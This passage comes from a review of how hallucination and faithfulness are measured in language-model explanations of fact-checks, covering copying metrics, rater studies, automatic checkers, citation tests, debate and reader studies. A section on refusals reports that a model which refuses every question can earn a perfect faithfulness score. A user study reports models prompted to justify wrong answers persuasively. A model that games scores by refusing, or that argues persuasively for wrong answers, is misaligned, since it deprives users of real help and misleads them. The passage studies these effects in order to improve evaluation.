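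For fact-checking, this is only a hypothesis, and it requires that some targets restate the claim. The FactCheck.org headlines in the T5 study often restate it, but the snippet model did not train on them, and nobody has reported how many of Full Fact's verdicts do. Restatements also come in several forms ("It is false that...", "The council did not..."), and if M forms are equally common, N has to exceed M(1 − e)/e. The models differ too, since the translation networks of 2018 learned only from sentence pairs, while T5 had already trained on a large amount of general text.

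Researchers could test the idea with a simple experiment. They would count the restated claims among the training targets, then decode from the same model with greedy search, a wide beam and sampling. If copying became more common as the beam widened, the search would be at least partly responsible. If the rate stayed the same, the copying would need another explanation, perhaps that the model has no other content to generate.

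### Coverage and density

Such an experiment needs a measure of partial copying. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised two for news summaries. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right and marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the source, then continues after that run. If F is the set of marked fragments, |f| the length of a fragment and |S| the length of the summary, then

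$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|, \qquad \text{Density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of words that come from the source. Density squares the length of each copied fragment, so one long fragment counts for more than the same number of scattered words.

The adequate Eastmere explanation is "False. The council closed three of Eastmere's twelve libraries, which is a quarter." It has 13 words. It shares one five-word fragment ("The council closed three of") and two single words ("twelve" and "libraries") with the article. Coverage is 7/13, or 0.54, and density is (25 + 1 + 1)/13, or 2.08. The values are quite different for the faulty explanation that only put "It is false that" before the claim.

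| Explanation | Coverage of claim | Density, claim | Coverage of evidence | Density, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.08 |
| Copies the claim | 0.73 | 8.07 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The two differ little in coverage of the evidence but more in density, and they differ clearly when compared with the claim. An evaluator who looks for input copying should therefore measure copying from the claim and from the evidence separately. Like ROUGE, coverage and density don't show whether a text is correct.

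### Quotation as a remedy

Unlike repeating the claim, repeating the evidence sentence that decides the verdict gives readers a reason to accept it, and they can find that sentence in the source. Some recent work therefore encourages models to copy from the evidence.

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) first examined six models' answers to 839 questions with supplied text. Models that copied more, as measured by coverage and density, hallucinated less. The sample of models is small, and the correlation is not surprising, because a copied passage is nearly certain to agree with its source. Long and colleagues then prompted models to copy heavily and trained models to prefer the resulting answers. With only 365 source examples, a version of Llama-3-8B trained this way scored 92.8% on the FaithEval test, compared with 80.2% for the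 best rival method.

The FaithEval questions came with deliberately false documents, and an answer counted as correct if it followed the document. The gain is therefore in faithfulness, and outside the test the same habit would make a model repeat a false snippet, a risk Long and colleagues acknowledge. On biomedical questions whose evidence experts had found clear, their training raised the same model's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had at first disagreed about the evidence, the gain was about two points, and a second model got slightly worse. Copying helps most when the evidence contains a sentence that answers the question. The Eastmere article does not state that three of twelve is a quarter, so a good explanation of that claim has to add that step.

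A model can also copy too much. Long and colleagues found that a rival method, CoCoLex, took 99% of its words from the supplied text, with a density of about 50. Their own model took 84%, with a density of about 10. They describe CoCoLex's behaviour as "blind copying" because it seldom picked out the relevant passage.

Quotation is a safeguard only if it is exact, and current models often misquote. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three frontier models they tested, reproduced the requested contract clauses exactly in only 56% of cases. Some errors replaced a word or character in the middle of a passage, and others ran past its end. Most correctly copied tokens had a large lead over the alternatives, much as in the translation networks of 2018, and the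 errors occurred where that lead was small. Models can learn to quote exactly when trained to do so. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised the smaller Qwen3-8B from 16% to 96% on contracts.

Software can catch altered quotations by searching for them in the source. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) applies this check to quotations from parents in ten interview transcripts. The quotations matched the transcripts word for word in 95.0% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, although the prompt had not said that quotations must be exact. Ignoring punctuation raised GPT-5.4's figure to 59.4%. The check can confirm that a parent said the words, but a person still has to judge whether they were the right words to quote.

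## Human raters and trained classifiers that score explanations

Software can find copied words by matching strings, but recognising a contradiction or an invented detail requires some understanding of the text. Feher and colleagues therefore paid people to judge explanations, then trained classifiers to predict those judgements. The ratings measure hallucination and self-contradiction, which ROUGE cannot do, but they cover only models that worked from full articles.

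### Five questions for 41 raters

The 2,621 explanations came from T5-base, T5-large and LED-base models trained on articles from all three fact-checking sources. The raters were 41 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small paid tasks) who had passed a qualification test. Three randomly chosen workers rated each explanation against its article. Feher and colleagues used only articles of 1,000 to 2,500 characters, or at most about 400 words, to limit how much the workers had to read. Articles this short fit within the models' input limits, so the models received evidence that was complete as well as clean.

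The first question asked for a score from 1 to 5 for how well the explanation captured the article's main idea. The other four were yes-or-no questions:

- Does the explanation contradict the article?
- Does it contradict itself?
- Does it contain new information that is not in the article?
- Would the rater use it to convince an opponent of the verdict?

No question asked about copied claims or missing facts.

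Some workers agreed with the others barely more often than if they had clicked at random, and some marked an explanation as both self-contradictory and convincing. Feher and colleagues kept only workers whose average agreement with their peers was above 0.75 (random yes-or-no answers would give 0.5). When this left two raters who disagreed, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5-turbo model) broke the tie on the questions about contradiction and new information. ChatGPT's agreement with the workers was higher than that of two thirds of the workers.

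| Fault | Explanations with a label | Faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 2,621 | 135 | 5.2% |
| Hallucination (new information) | 2,621 | 167 | 6.4% |
| Evidence contradiction | 2,488 | 384 | 15.4% |

About one explanation in twenty contradicted itself even though the model had a short, relevant and complete article, so noisy evidence can't be the only cause of self-contradiction. It is impossible to tell from these ratings whether noisy evidence makes the problem worse, because nobody rated the snippet models' explanations. Rating 200 of them with the same questions would have been enough to detect a tripling of the self-contradiction rate.

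Evidence contradictions were more than twice as common as hallucinations, although by the definition used here every evidence contradiction is also a hallucination. The wording of the question probably explains this. A rater who sees "four libraries" where the article has "three" may regard the number as wrong but not as new information. Counting evidence contradictions as hallucinations would raise the hallucination rate to at least 15%, and to around 22% if no explanation had both faults.

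### How far the raters agreed

Feher and colleagues report "perfect agreement" of 12% for hallucination, 20% for evidence contradiction and 24% for self-contradiction. If this is the share of explanations on which all three raters gave the same answer, 12% is strangely low. Three people tossing coins would all get heads one time in eight and all get tails one time in eight, so they would be unanimous 25% of the time. Raters who favour one answer would be unanimous more often. If each answers "yes" with probability p, the chance of a unanimous result is

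$$p^3 + (1-p)^3 = 1 - 3p(1-p),$$

which is lowest, at one quarter, when p is one half. At p = 5% it is 86%.

Careless raters would therefore score well above 12%. With randomly assigned raters who answer independently, the share of unanimous answers can't fall far below a quarter. The annotation form offered only "yes" and "no", so a third option such as "unsure" can't explain the figure. At least two of three people must agree on a yes-or-no question, so perfect and partial agreement should add up to 100%, but for hallucination they add up to 78%. The paper defines neither term, and the 12% probably measures something other than unanimity among three raters, so it is not good evidence that people cannot recognise a hallucination.

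The filter raises a more serious doubt about the final labels. When a fault is rare, a worker who clicks "no" without reading will agree with careful colleagues nearly every time, while one who notices faults that others miss will disagree with them and may be excluded. The true rates could be higher than 5% and 6%. Annotators also missed many hallucinated passages in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked such passages. Yu and colleagues report that when two annotators independently reviewed 408 of its texts, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

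### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

To automate the ratings, Feher and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a transformer that assigns labels to text. They trained a separate model for each question on 2,100 explanations and tested it on the other 521. About 27 of those 521 would be self-contradictory, so a program that always answered "no" to the question about self-contradiction would be about 94.8% accurate without finding any contradictions.

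They therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of faulty explanations that a classifier flags (hits), FN the number it misses, FP the number of sound explanations it flags (false alarms) and TN the number it correctly passes. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The value is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for random guesses and −1 if every prediction is wrong. For a program that always answers "no", the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

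A hypothetical classifier with 19 hits, 8 misses, 8 false alarms and 486 correct passes has an MCC of (19 × 486 − 8 × 8)/(27 × 494), or about 0.69. Its accuracy is 96.9%, only two points above that of a useless program that passes every explanation. The best DeBERTa models reached a similar MCC of about 0.7 on the more objective questions, and did best on evidence contradictions. With so few positive cases, turning just one of the eight misses into a hit would raise the MCC in the example from 0.69 to 0.71.

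Predicting whether people would find an explanation convincing was much harder, and the larger DeBERTa model did worse at it than the smaller one. For overall quality, the models' errors were no smaller than those from always guessing the same score, although the models ranked explanations somewhat better than chance.

A classifier this accurate could have given a rough estimate of the missing self-contradiction rate for snippet explanations. The one in the example detects 70% of self-contradictions and wrongly flags 1.6% of sound explanations. If 15% of the snippet explanations contradicted themselves, it would flag about 12% of all snippet explanations, compared with 5% of the article explanations. But the classifiers were trained only on explanations based on articles, and they might miss the snippet model's cruder faults, such as "military spending, not military spending".

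### Checkers that compare a text with its evidence

Most current checkers do not depend on the raters of one study. Many build on entailment models, which take two texts and predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When these models check an explanation, the first text is the evidence and the second is a sentence from the explanation.

RT4CHART, the checker by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to label claims as entailed, contradicted or baseless. It splits the answer into single claims and compares each with overlapping blocks of 25 sentences from the evidence, then with the evidence as a whole. The second comparison helps when the support for a claim is scattered. In Yu and colleagues' free-trial example, one claim is that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days. This follows from three sentences. One restricts the extension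 to the free trial, another restricts it to verified new users, and the third gives its length. The example uses blocks of two sentences, so no block contains all three, and only the comparison with the full policy finds the support. RT4CHART flags an answer if even one claim is contradicted or baseless.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge claims and give a reason for each verdict. During training, they rewarded a reason if it helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. Over 12 test sets, FaithLens had a slightly higher average score than GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the cost. Its reasons are also generated explanations, so they can contain hallucinations. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the reasons only where the verdict was correct, and for readability, helpfulness and informativeness rather than faithfulness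 to the document.

A cheaper method needs no model trained for checking. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured how much more probable a sentence becomes when a language model can see the evidence. Let a_t be the probability of the sentence's t-th token when the model can see the evidence, and b_t its probability when the model cannot. For a sentence with n tokens, the score is

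$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{a_t}{b_t}.$$

Suppose the token "three" in "The council closed three libraries" has a probability of 90% with the Eastmere article and 10% without it. It contributes log 9, or about 2.2, to the sum. The words "a petition saved the rest" should be about equally improbable with or without the article, so they should contribute almost nothing. The detector flags sentences whose sum is small.

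| Study | Test set | Measure | Score | Scores of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | RAGTruth++ (408 texts) | F1 | 0.776 | Vectara 0.424 |
| Yu and colleagues | RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 texts) | F1 | 0.845 | Vectara 0.724 |
| Si and colleagues | 12 sets, including summaries and RAG answers | Macro F1 | 86.4 | GPT-5.2 86.1, MiniCheck 80.7 |
| Bouke | RAGTruth (600 texts) | AUC | 0.717–0.745 | Entailment model 0.721, MiniCheck 0.831, LLM judge 0.853 |
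| Bouke | TofuEval (884 meeting summaries) | AUC | 0.700 | MiniCheck 0.788, LLM judge 0.881 |
| Bouke | RAGBench (598 short answers) | AUC | 0.603 | MiniCheck 0.647, LLM judge 0.714 |

Vectara is a commercial checker, MiniCheck is a model trained to compare claims with documents, and the LLM judge is a prompted language model with 14 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. RAGTruth++ and RAGTruth-Enhance are versions of RAGTruth with corrected labels.

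Claim splitting is less valuable than RT4CHART's lead over Vectara suggests. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini, the model RT4CHART runs on, scored 0.727 on RAGTruth++. RT4CHART's extra steps were much more useful for locating the fault within an answer, where they raised F1 from 0.081 to 0.404.

Bouke's smallest version used about one forty-seventh of the LLM judge's computation. It suits a first pass over many sentences, but it has a systematic weakness with facts the language model learned in training. The evidence hardly changes the probability of a sentence that states such a fact, so the detector may flag the sentence even though the evidence supports it. This probably contributes to the poor result on RAGBench, where a model can often answer the questions from parametric knowledge.

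The choice of checker can change the reported hallucination rate. The ratio of flagged texts to faulty texts equals the checker's recall divided by its precision. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini had a recall of 0.920 and a precision of 0.781, so it flagged 18% more texts than human raters had labeled faulty. With GLM-4.7, it flagged 50% more. On RAGTruth++, the GPT-4o mini version flagged 15% fewer. Using the same checker for clean and noisy evidence removes some of this variation, but only if the checker makes the same errors on both. Noisy evidence is often long and inconsistent, which may also make checking harder.

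### Metrics tested on fact-checking explanations

Metrics that work well on summaries may not work well on fact-checks. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) tested four older metrics on explanations that Llama 3.1 8B had written for 350 PolitiFact claims. G-Eval asks a language model for a grade, and in this test Llama 3.1 8B graded its own explanations. UniEval has a fine-tuned model answer a yes-or-no question about the text. FactCC is a classifier trained on summaries with artificial errors. QAGS turns each sentence into a question, answers it from the evidence and compares the answer with the sentence.

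The four metrics did not rank the explanations in a similar order, as they should if they all measured faithfulness. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.12 and 0.09 for every pair of metrics.

Marinov then added sentences that the evidence did not support. Some were unrelated to the claim, while others were on topic, like the invented petition in the Eastmere example. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

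| Metric | Original explanation | With three unrelated sentences | With three on-topic, unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| G-Eval | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| QAGS | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

FactCC and UniEval scores responded strongly to off-topic additions but not to plausible inventions, which are the more likely kind of hallucination in practice. When the additions were on topic, only G-Eval's average fell, and not by much. The way Marinov used FactCC may have contributed to its failure. FactCC can process only short texts, so Marinov split the evidence into parts and counted a sentence as faithful if FactCC accepted it against any part. This gives an invented sentence many chances to pass when the evidence is long.

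G-Eval and UniEval also scored the journalists' explanations lower than the model's, which Marinov interprets as a bias towards machine-written text. But the lower scores could be accurate, because journalists may add facts that are not in the supplied evidence.

Because its models were small and old, the thesis doesn't show that all automatic checking fails on fact-checks. In Bouke's tests, the LLM judge did best on all three benchmarks, but none of them consisted of fact-checking explanations. A better judge of faithfulness would still overlook some faults. For example, *Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Bordea, 2025), a companion thesis, found that the small models Gemma and Phi sometimes repeated the claim and explained little or nothing.

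### Errors in explanations written without evidence

In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used human annotators to sort errors in model explanations by type. Eleven language models each explained their verdicts on 2,000 Chinese news claims, working from the claims alone. Annotators then compared the explanations with evidence from fact-checking sites. Two people labelled each explanation, and a third settled disagreements. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.76, which is usually considered substantial. The annotators found flaws in 4,891 of the 22,000 explanations.

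| Error | What it covers | Flawed explanations | With a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Invented support for the verdict | 1,703 | 132 |
| Factual inconsistency | Conflict with real-world facts | 1,340 | 71 |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | A conclusion drawn from superficial grounds | 716 | 58 |
| Under-informativeness | Excessive caution and little content | 451 | 27 |
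| Context inconsistency | Conflict with the user's input | 362 | 68 |
| Logical inconsistency | Conflict within the explanation | 314 | 72 |
| Instruction inconsistency | Failure to do the task | 5 | 0 |

Fabrication is the largest category at 35%, which is unsurprising when a model must justify a verdict and has no documents to cite. In one case, a model confirmed a false story that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people, and cited a police report and the local government. These figures come from explanations generated without evidence, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for noisy evidence.

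The claim's wording also mattered. Guo and colleagues took claims that had previously led to errors and rephrased them as questions, and GPT-4o's fabrication rate fell to 14%. Some of the invented support seems to come from a tendency to agree with confident statements, which better documents might not fix.

Logical inconsistency, the category that corresponds to self-contradiction, affected 1.4% of the 22,000 explanations, compared with 5.2% of those rated for Feher and colleagues. The newer models may be more consistent, but the difference could also come from how errors were counted. The seven category counts add up to exactly 4,891, the number of flawed explanations, so each has only one label, and a self-contradictory text that also invents a police report may count only as a fabrication. A test that checks only verdicts would miss the 23% of self-contradictory explanations that came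 with a correct verdict, compared with 8% of fabrications.

### Refusals that raise faithfulness scores

A model that refuses every question makes no unsupported statements and can have a perfect faithfulness score.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in long stretches of Balzac's fiction and asked four models about them. In one test, with most of the facts near the middle of the text, ChatGPT-5-mini answered 60% of the questions about stated facts correctly and had a faithfulness score of 80%. The researchers then told it to answer "not mentioned" where the text had no answer and added "Don't make it up." Its scores on stated facts and on questions that required an inference both fell to 0%, while its faithfulness score rose to 100%.

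If a model answers a share a of the questions and a share h of those answers contain a hallucination, its faithfulness score over all questions is 1 − ah. With h fixed at 20%, the score is 80% for a model that answers every question and 95% for one that answers a quarter of the questions.

This can reverse a comparison between clean and noisy evidence. Suppose a model with clean evidence answers every question and hallucinates in 10% of its answers, for a score of 90%. With noisy evidence it refuses half the questions and hallucinates in 16% of the rest, so its score rises to 92% even though a larger share of its answers contain hallucinations. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting a and h separately and by counting refusals according to whether the evidence contained an answer, since refusing is correct when it did not. Short, vague explanations can raise the score in the same way, but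 they are harder to detect than refusals because detecting them requires a measure of completeness.

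## Evidence chosen by people and by GPT-4

In the snippet experiment, the articles stated the verdict and the snippets did not, so the two kinds of evidence differed in more than noise. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) made a closer comparison in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. They took both kinds of evidence from the same fact-checking article, gave the model the verdict every time, and varied only whether people or the model that would write the explanation picked the passages.

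The study's two versions reach opposite conclusions. The first, from June 2024, suggested that people need not select the evidence, because models explained claims about as well or better with evidence they selected themselves. The conference version, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), calls human-curated evidence "essential".

### Two selections from one article

The 100 claims come from PolitiHop, a dataset introduced in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020). Each claim comes with passages, mostly single sentences, from the PolitiFact article about it. Annotators marked sets of sentences that together justify the verdict, and 24.8% of the claims need only one sentence.

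GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote one explanation from the human selection and another from its own. To make its selection, a model read the numbered passages and returned the numbers of the smallest set that would establish the verdict. The model was given a second prompt to write a paragraph with bracketed citations, citing each passage only once and never citing two in the same sentence.

Returning numbers instead of copied text avoids misquotation. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) also found that misquotation was common when they asked newer models to copy out evidence for Czech and Slovak claims.

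One PolitiHop claim is that Facebook would donate a dollar every time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. People chose passages 9, 10 and 11 as evidence, while GPT-4 chose 6, 9, 10, 12 and 14. Two passages are in both selections, so GPT-4's precision is 2/5 and its recall is 2/3 when measured against the human selection. Its averages over all the claims were similar, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.75. GPT-4 chose an average of 5.1 passages per claim, and people chose 3.2.

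### Masking and recovering citations

To test whether the citations were in the right places, Xing and colleagues removed some and asked people to put them back. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pick one of the passages the model received and delete every citation to it from the explanation, leaving the other citations in place.
2. Show an annotator the claim, the verdict, the passages and the edited explanation, and ask which sentences should cite the chosen passage. The annotator may select one sentence, several or none.
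3. Compare the annotator's selection A with the set C of sentences that originally cited the passage.

F1 combines precision and recall as it does for ROUGE, but here they count sentences:

$$P = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

In the Facebook example, passage 9 states that Facebook does not make donations based on shares. After the citation to this passage is deleted, an annotator selects two sentences, one about Facebook not making donations and one that begins "Though it might initially appear benign". Only the first had cited passage 9, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

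The annotator sees the whole explanation, which is an advantage over ordinary entailment checks. A checker that compares sentences with a passage one at a time may reject a sentence that begins "This increased visibility" because it makes little sense alone.

A good citation can still get a low score. Suppose an explanation of the Eastmere claim includes "Eastmere had twelve libraries in 2015 [1]" and "Nine of the original twelve are still open [3]". The number twelve comes from passage 1 in both sentences, so a careful annotator may well select both sentences for that passage. F1 then falls to 0.67, although the model cited the passage once, as the prompt required. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes a related weakness in tests on long visual documents, where scoring fails if a fact appears in several places but only one is accepted.

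An explanation can also score highly despite a serious error. Suppose it contains "The council closed four libraries in 2017 [2]", but the cited passage gives the number as three. Any annotator will still see that the sentence should cite the passage about the closures, so the citation earns a perfect score. An invented sentence without a citation might not affect the score. Masking and recovery therefore measures whether citations are in the expected places, which is only loosely related to how much a model hallucinates.

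### Why the conclusion changed

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk annotated each explanation, but for only one passage. For the conference version, Xing and colleagues also used language models as annotators, which made it affordable to test every passage. The table gives average F1 scores from the human and GPT-4 annotations. For usefulness, the human annotators rated from 0 to 100 how well the explanation clarified whether the claim was true.

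| Writer | Evidence chosen by | F1, people, one passage | F1, GPT-4, same passage | F1, GPT-4, every passage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | People | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 | People | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 66.2 |

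Human annotators rated GPT-4 better on both measures when it used evidence it had chosen itself, and found that the choice of evidence made little difference to the other two models. In GPT-4's ratings, all three models did better with evidence chosen by people once the test covered every passage.

For explanations by GPT-4, the result reversed because the annotators changed from people to language models, not because coverage was wider. On the same passages that people had judged, GPT-4 as an annotator already rated the human selection higher, by 0.69 to 0.62, and so did all five of the other language models that Xing and colleagues tried. Coverage did matter for explanations by the weaker models. When the test grew from one passage to all of them, the human selection's lead rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for GPT-3.5, and a deficit of 0.05 became a lead of 0.10 for Llama 2.

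It is hard to say whether the human annotators or GPT-4 were more reliable. GPT-4 nearly always found the sentence that had carried the citation, with a recall of at least 0.95 on explanations it had written itself, but it tended to select other sentences too. On the sampled passages, its precision was 0.59 for the human selection of evidence and 0.50 for its own. A larger set of related passages leads to a longer explanation, with more sentences that could plausibly cite any one passage, so precision could fall even if every citation were correct. The human annotators missed more of the right sentences, and they agreed with one another less about explanations based on the human selection, which may have lowered that selection's score.

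The conference version also reports that 31% of GPT-4's explanations were fully attributed when it used the human selection, compared with 9% when it used its own selection. By a rough calculation, most of this drop comes from the number of citations, since an explanation with more citations has more chances to fail. If each citation passes independently with probability q, an explanation with k citations passes with probability q^k. A share of 31% with 3.16 citations implies a q of about 0.69, which would give 15% with 5.07 citations.

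### Fuller evidence or noisier evidence

The evidence GPT-4 selected for itself probably contained little or no noise, so its success with that evidence gives little reason to doubt that noise is harmful. All the passages came from a journalist's article about the claim being checked. In the Facebook example, the passages that only GPT-4 chose include one about a 2015 statement by the Better Business Bureau and one about scammers selling the page, both of which help explain the scam. Passage 6, which reports that Facebook had flagged the post, is less useful but still on topic.

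The precision of 0.40 also makes GPT-4's selections look worse than they were. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), articles in PolitiHop's test set have an average of 4.08 marked sets of evidence. Where a claim had several sets, Xing and colleagues picked one at random as the human selection, so a passage that GPT-4 took from another valid set would count as a mistake. The annotators had looked for enough sentences to justify a verdict, and a good explanation may need more. GPT-4's evidence was probably fuller, which would explain its higher usefulness ratings.

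Supplying the verdict also made the models less vulnerable to noisy evidence. Much of the harm from such evidence comes from leading a model to the wrong conclusion, as misleading captions did with Grok. A model that has already been told the claim is false can ignore a passage suggesting it is true.

Xing and colleagues also examined the worst-scoring explanations and found fabricated statements in 60% of them. Because this figure covers only the worst explanations, it is not an overall hallucination rate. They attribute the fabrications to parametric knowledge, which is what the models learned in training. If so, irrelevant passages were not the source. This agrees with the human evaluation of T5 and LED, in which raters found hallucinations even when the evidence was a short, complete article.

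Poor evidence may still cause hallucinations whose content comes from parametric knowledge. A model told to justify "False" with three sentences may lack some of the facts it needs, and it can get those only from its training. Counting fabrications separately for evidence chosen by people and by GPT-4, and for claims with sufficient and insufficient passages, would help to settle whether this happens.

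A more recent experiment used evidence that really was noisy and let the model decide the verdict. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with different evidence for 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The model reached the right verdict on 55 claims with evidence chosen by human annotators, 51 with no evidence, and only 24 with passages found by a simple word-matching search. A second round of searching, which the model could request when unsure, raised this last figure to 30.

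Bad evidence was therefore much worse than none, though some of the verdicts marked wrong may have been faithful to the evidence. The model could answer that the evidence was insufficient, which is a faithful response to three useless passages but counts as wrong if the correct label is "refuted". The high score without evidence suggests that the model knew many of the claims from training. The effect was much smaller on 55 climate claims from social media, where the model gave 39 correct verdicts with human-chosen evidence, 38 with none and 33 with retrieved passages. Usmanova and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so their results don't show how the evidence affected the explanations.

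### Debate between models as a remedy

A few months before Xing and colleagues' study, *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used PolitiHop to look for errors directly in the explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote each explanation from a claim, its verdict and the evidence, and people marked nine types of error. In six of them, the model either misrepresents an entity (a name, date or quantity), event or noun phrase in the source, or invents one. The other three are incoherent reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence.

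The paper's remedy has several copies of the model criticise an explanation before one revises it. Two "debaters" each list its errors and suggest corrections. Each then reads the other's list, adds errors it had missed and removes points it now labels wrong. A "judge" checks whether the two lists agree. If they don't, the debaters repeat the exchange, up to a fixed number of rounds. Finally, a "refiner" rewrites the explanation using both lists. According to the paper, only one debater is given the nine error types, but the published prompts give them to both.

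| Method | Faithful explanations, out of 20 | Errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | 25 |
| Reasoning written out before the answer | 1 | 42 |
| One model criticising and revising its own text | 4 | 32 |
| Debate between models | 6 | 17 |

Debate reduced the number of errors by about a third, but it produced only two more faithful explanations than the plain prompt. With 20 examples per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues state that 80% of the plain explanations included hallucinated details. Their measure doesn't support a claim that strong, because one of its nine error types is irrelevant evidence. Their example of this type is a sentence about the comedian Jeff Foxworthy being famous for his "redneck" jokes, which is irrelevant but not hallucinated, since the source contains that fact.

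The debaters' criticisms were unreliable too. In one example, a viral post credited Foxworthy with a list of political jokes he did not write. GPT-3.5's first explanation correctly noted that the claim "suggests" he wrote it, but a debater marked this as an error, arguing that the claim only falsely attributes the list to him. Automatic scoring could not have exposed such mistakes, because GPT-4 Turbo gave all four methods average faithfulness scores of at least 4.7 out of 5, and its scores barely correlated with the human judgements (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was at most 0.15).

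Later research on debate mostly aimed for correct answers rather than faithfulness to the evidence, according to the review in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026). *Tool-MAD* (2026) is an exception. Its debaters fetch their own documents, and the debate continues if their answers get a low score for faithfulness to those documents.

### Whether readers notice

Usefulness ratings from Xing and colleagues suggest that readers may not catch what automatic checks miss. When people chose the evidence, raters found GPT-3.5's explanations more useful than GPT-4's (72.5 against 66.9), although GPT-3.5's citations scored lower (0.52 against 0.63). The raters had just searched each explanation for sentences with a missing citation, so they had read it more closely than most readers would. Xing and colleagues conclude that an explanation can seem helpful and still mislead.

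An explanation can make errors harder to spot. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only a language model's explanation. The model was instructed to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong, much as the models in the PolitiHop studies had to justify a given verdict.

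People who saw the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for the full article and 64.7% for the paragraphs. Overall accuracy differed less, at 80.8% with the explanation, 85.7% with the article and 83.1% with the paragraphs, because accepting nearly every answer works well when 70% of them are right. If d is the share of wrong answers that a group caught, its acceptance rate minus its accuracy equals 0.3 − 0.6d. By this formula, people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation.

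In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a less worrying pattern when readers had the explanation and the evidence together. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open on the same page. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the model's certainty was high for some verdicts and low for others. One group got explanations of the verdict, a second got explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third got neither.

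| Measure | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions based partly on the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Decisions based partly on the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |

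The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how often they followed wrong verdicts, so the explanations did not noticeably mislead people. The explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence. Some participants wrote that they had caught the model's errors by comparing its explanations with the evidence, which was fairly easy because the explanations quoted the evidence they were based on.

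Several features of the design favoured careful reading. In early trials, participants read the evidence and largely ignored the AI system, so Warren and colleagues stopped asking whether the claim was true and instead asked whether to use the system's verdict. They also edited some of the explanations for clarity. Participants could avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research, without having to identify an error. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse people would have done without it.

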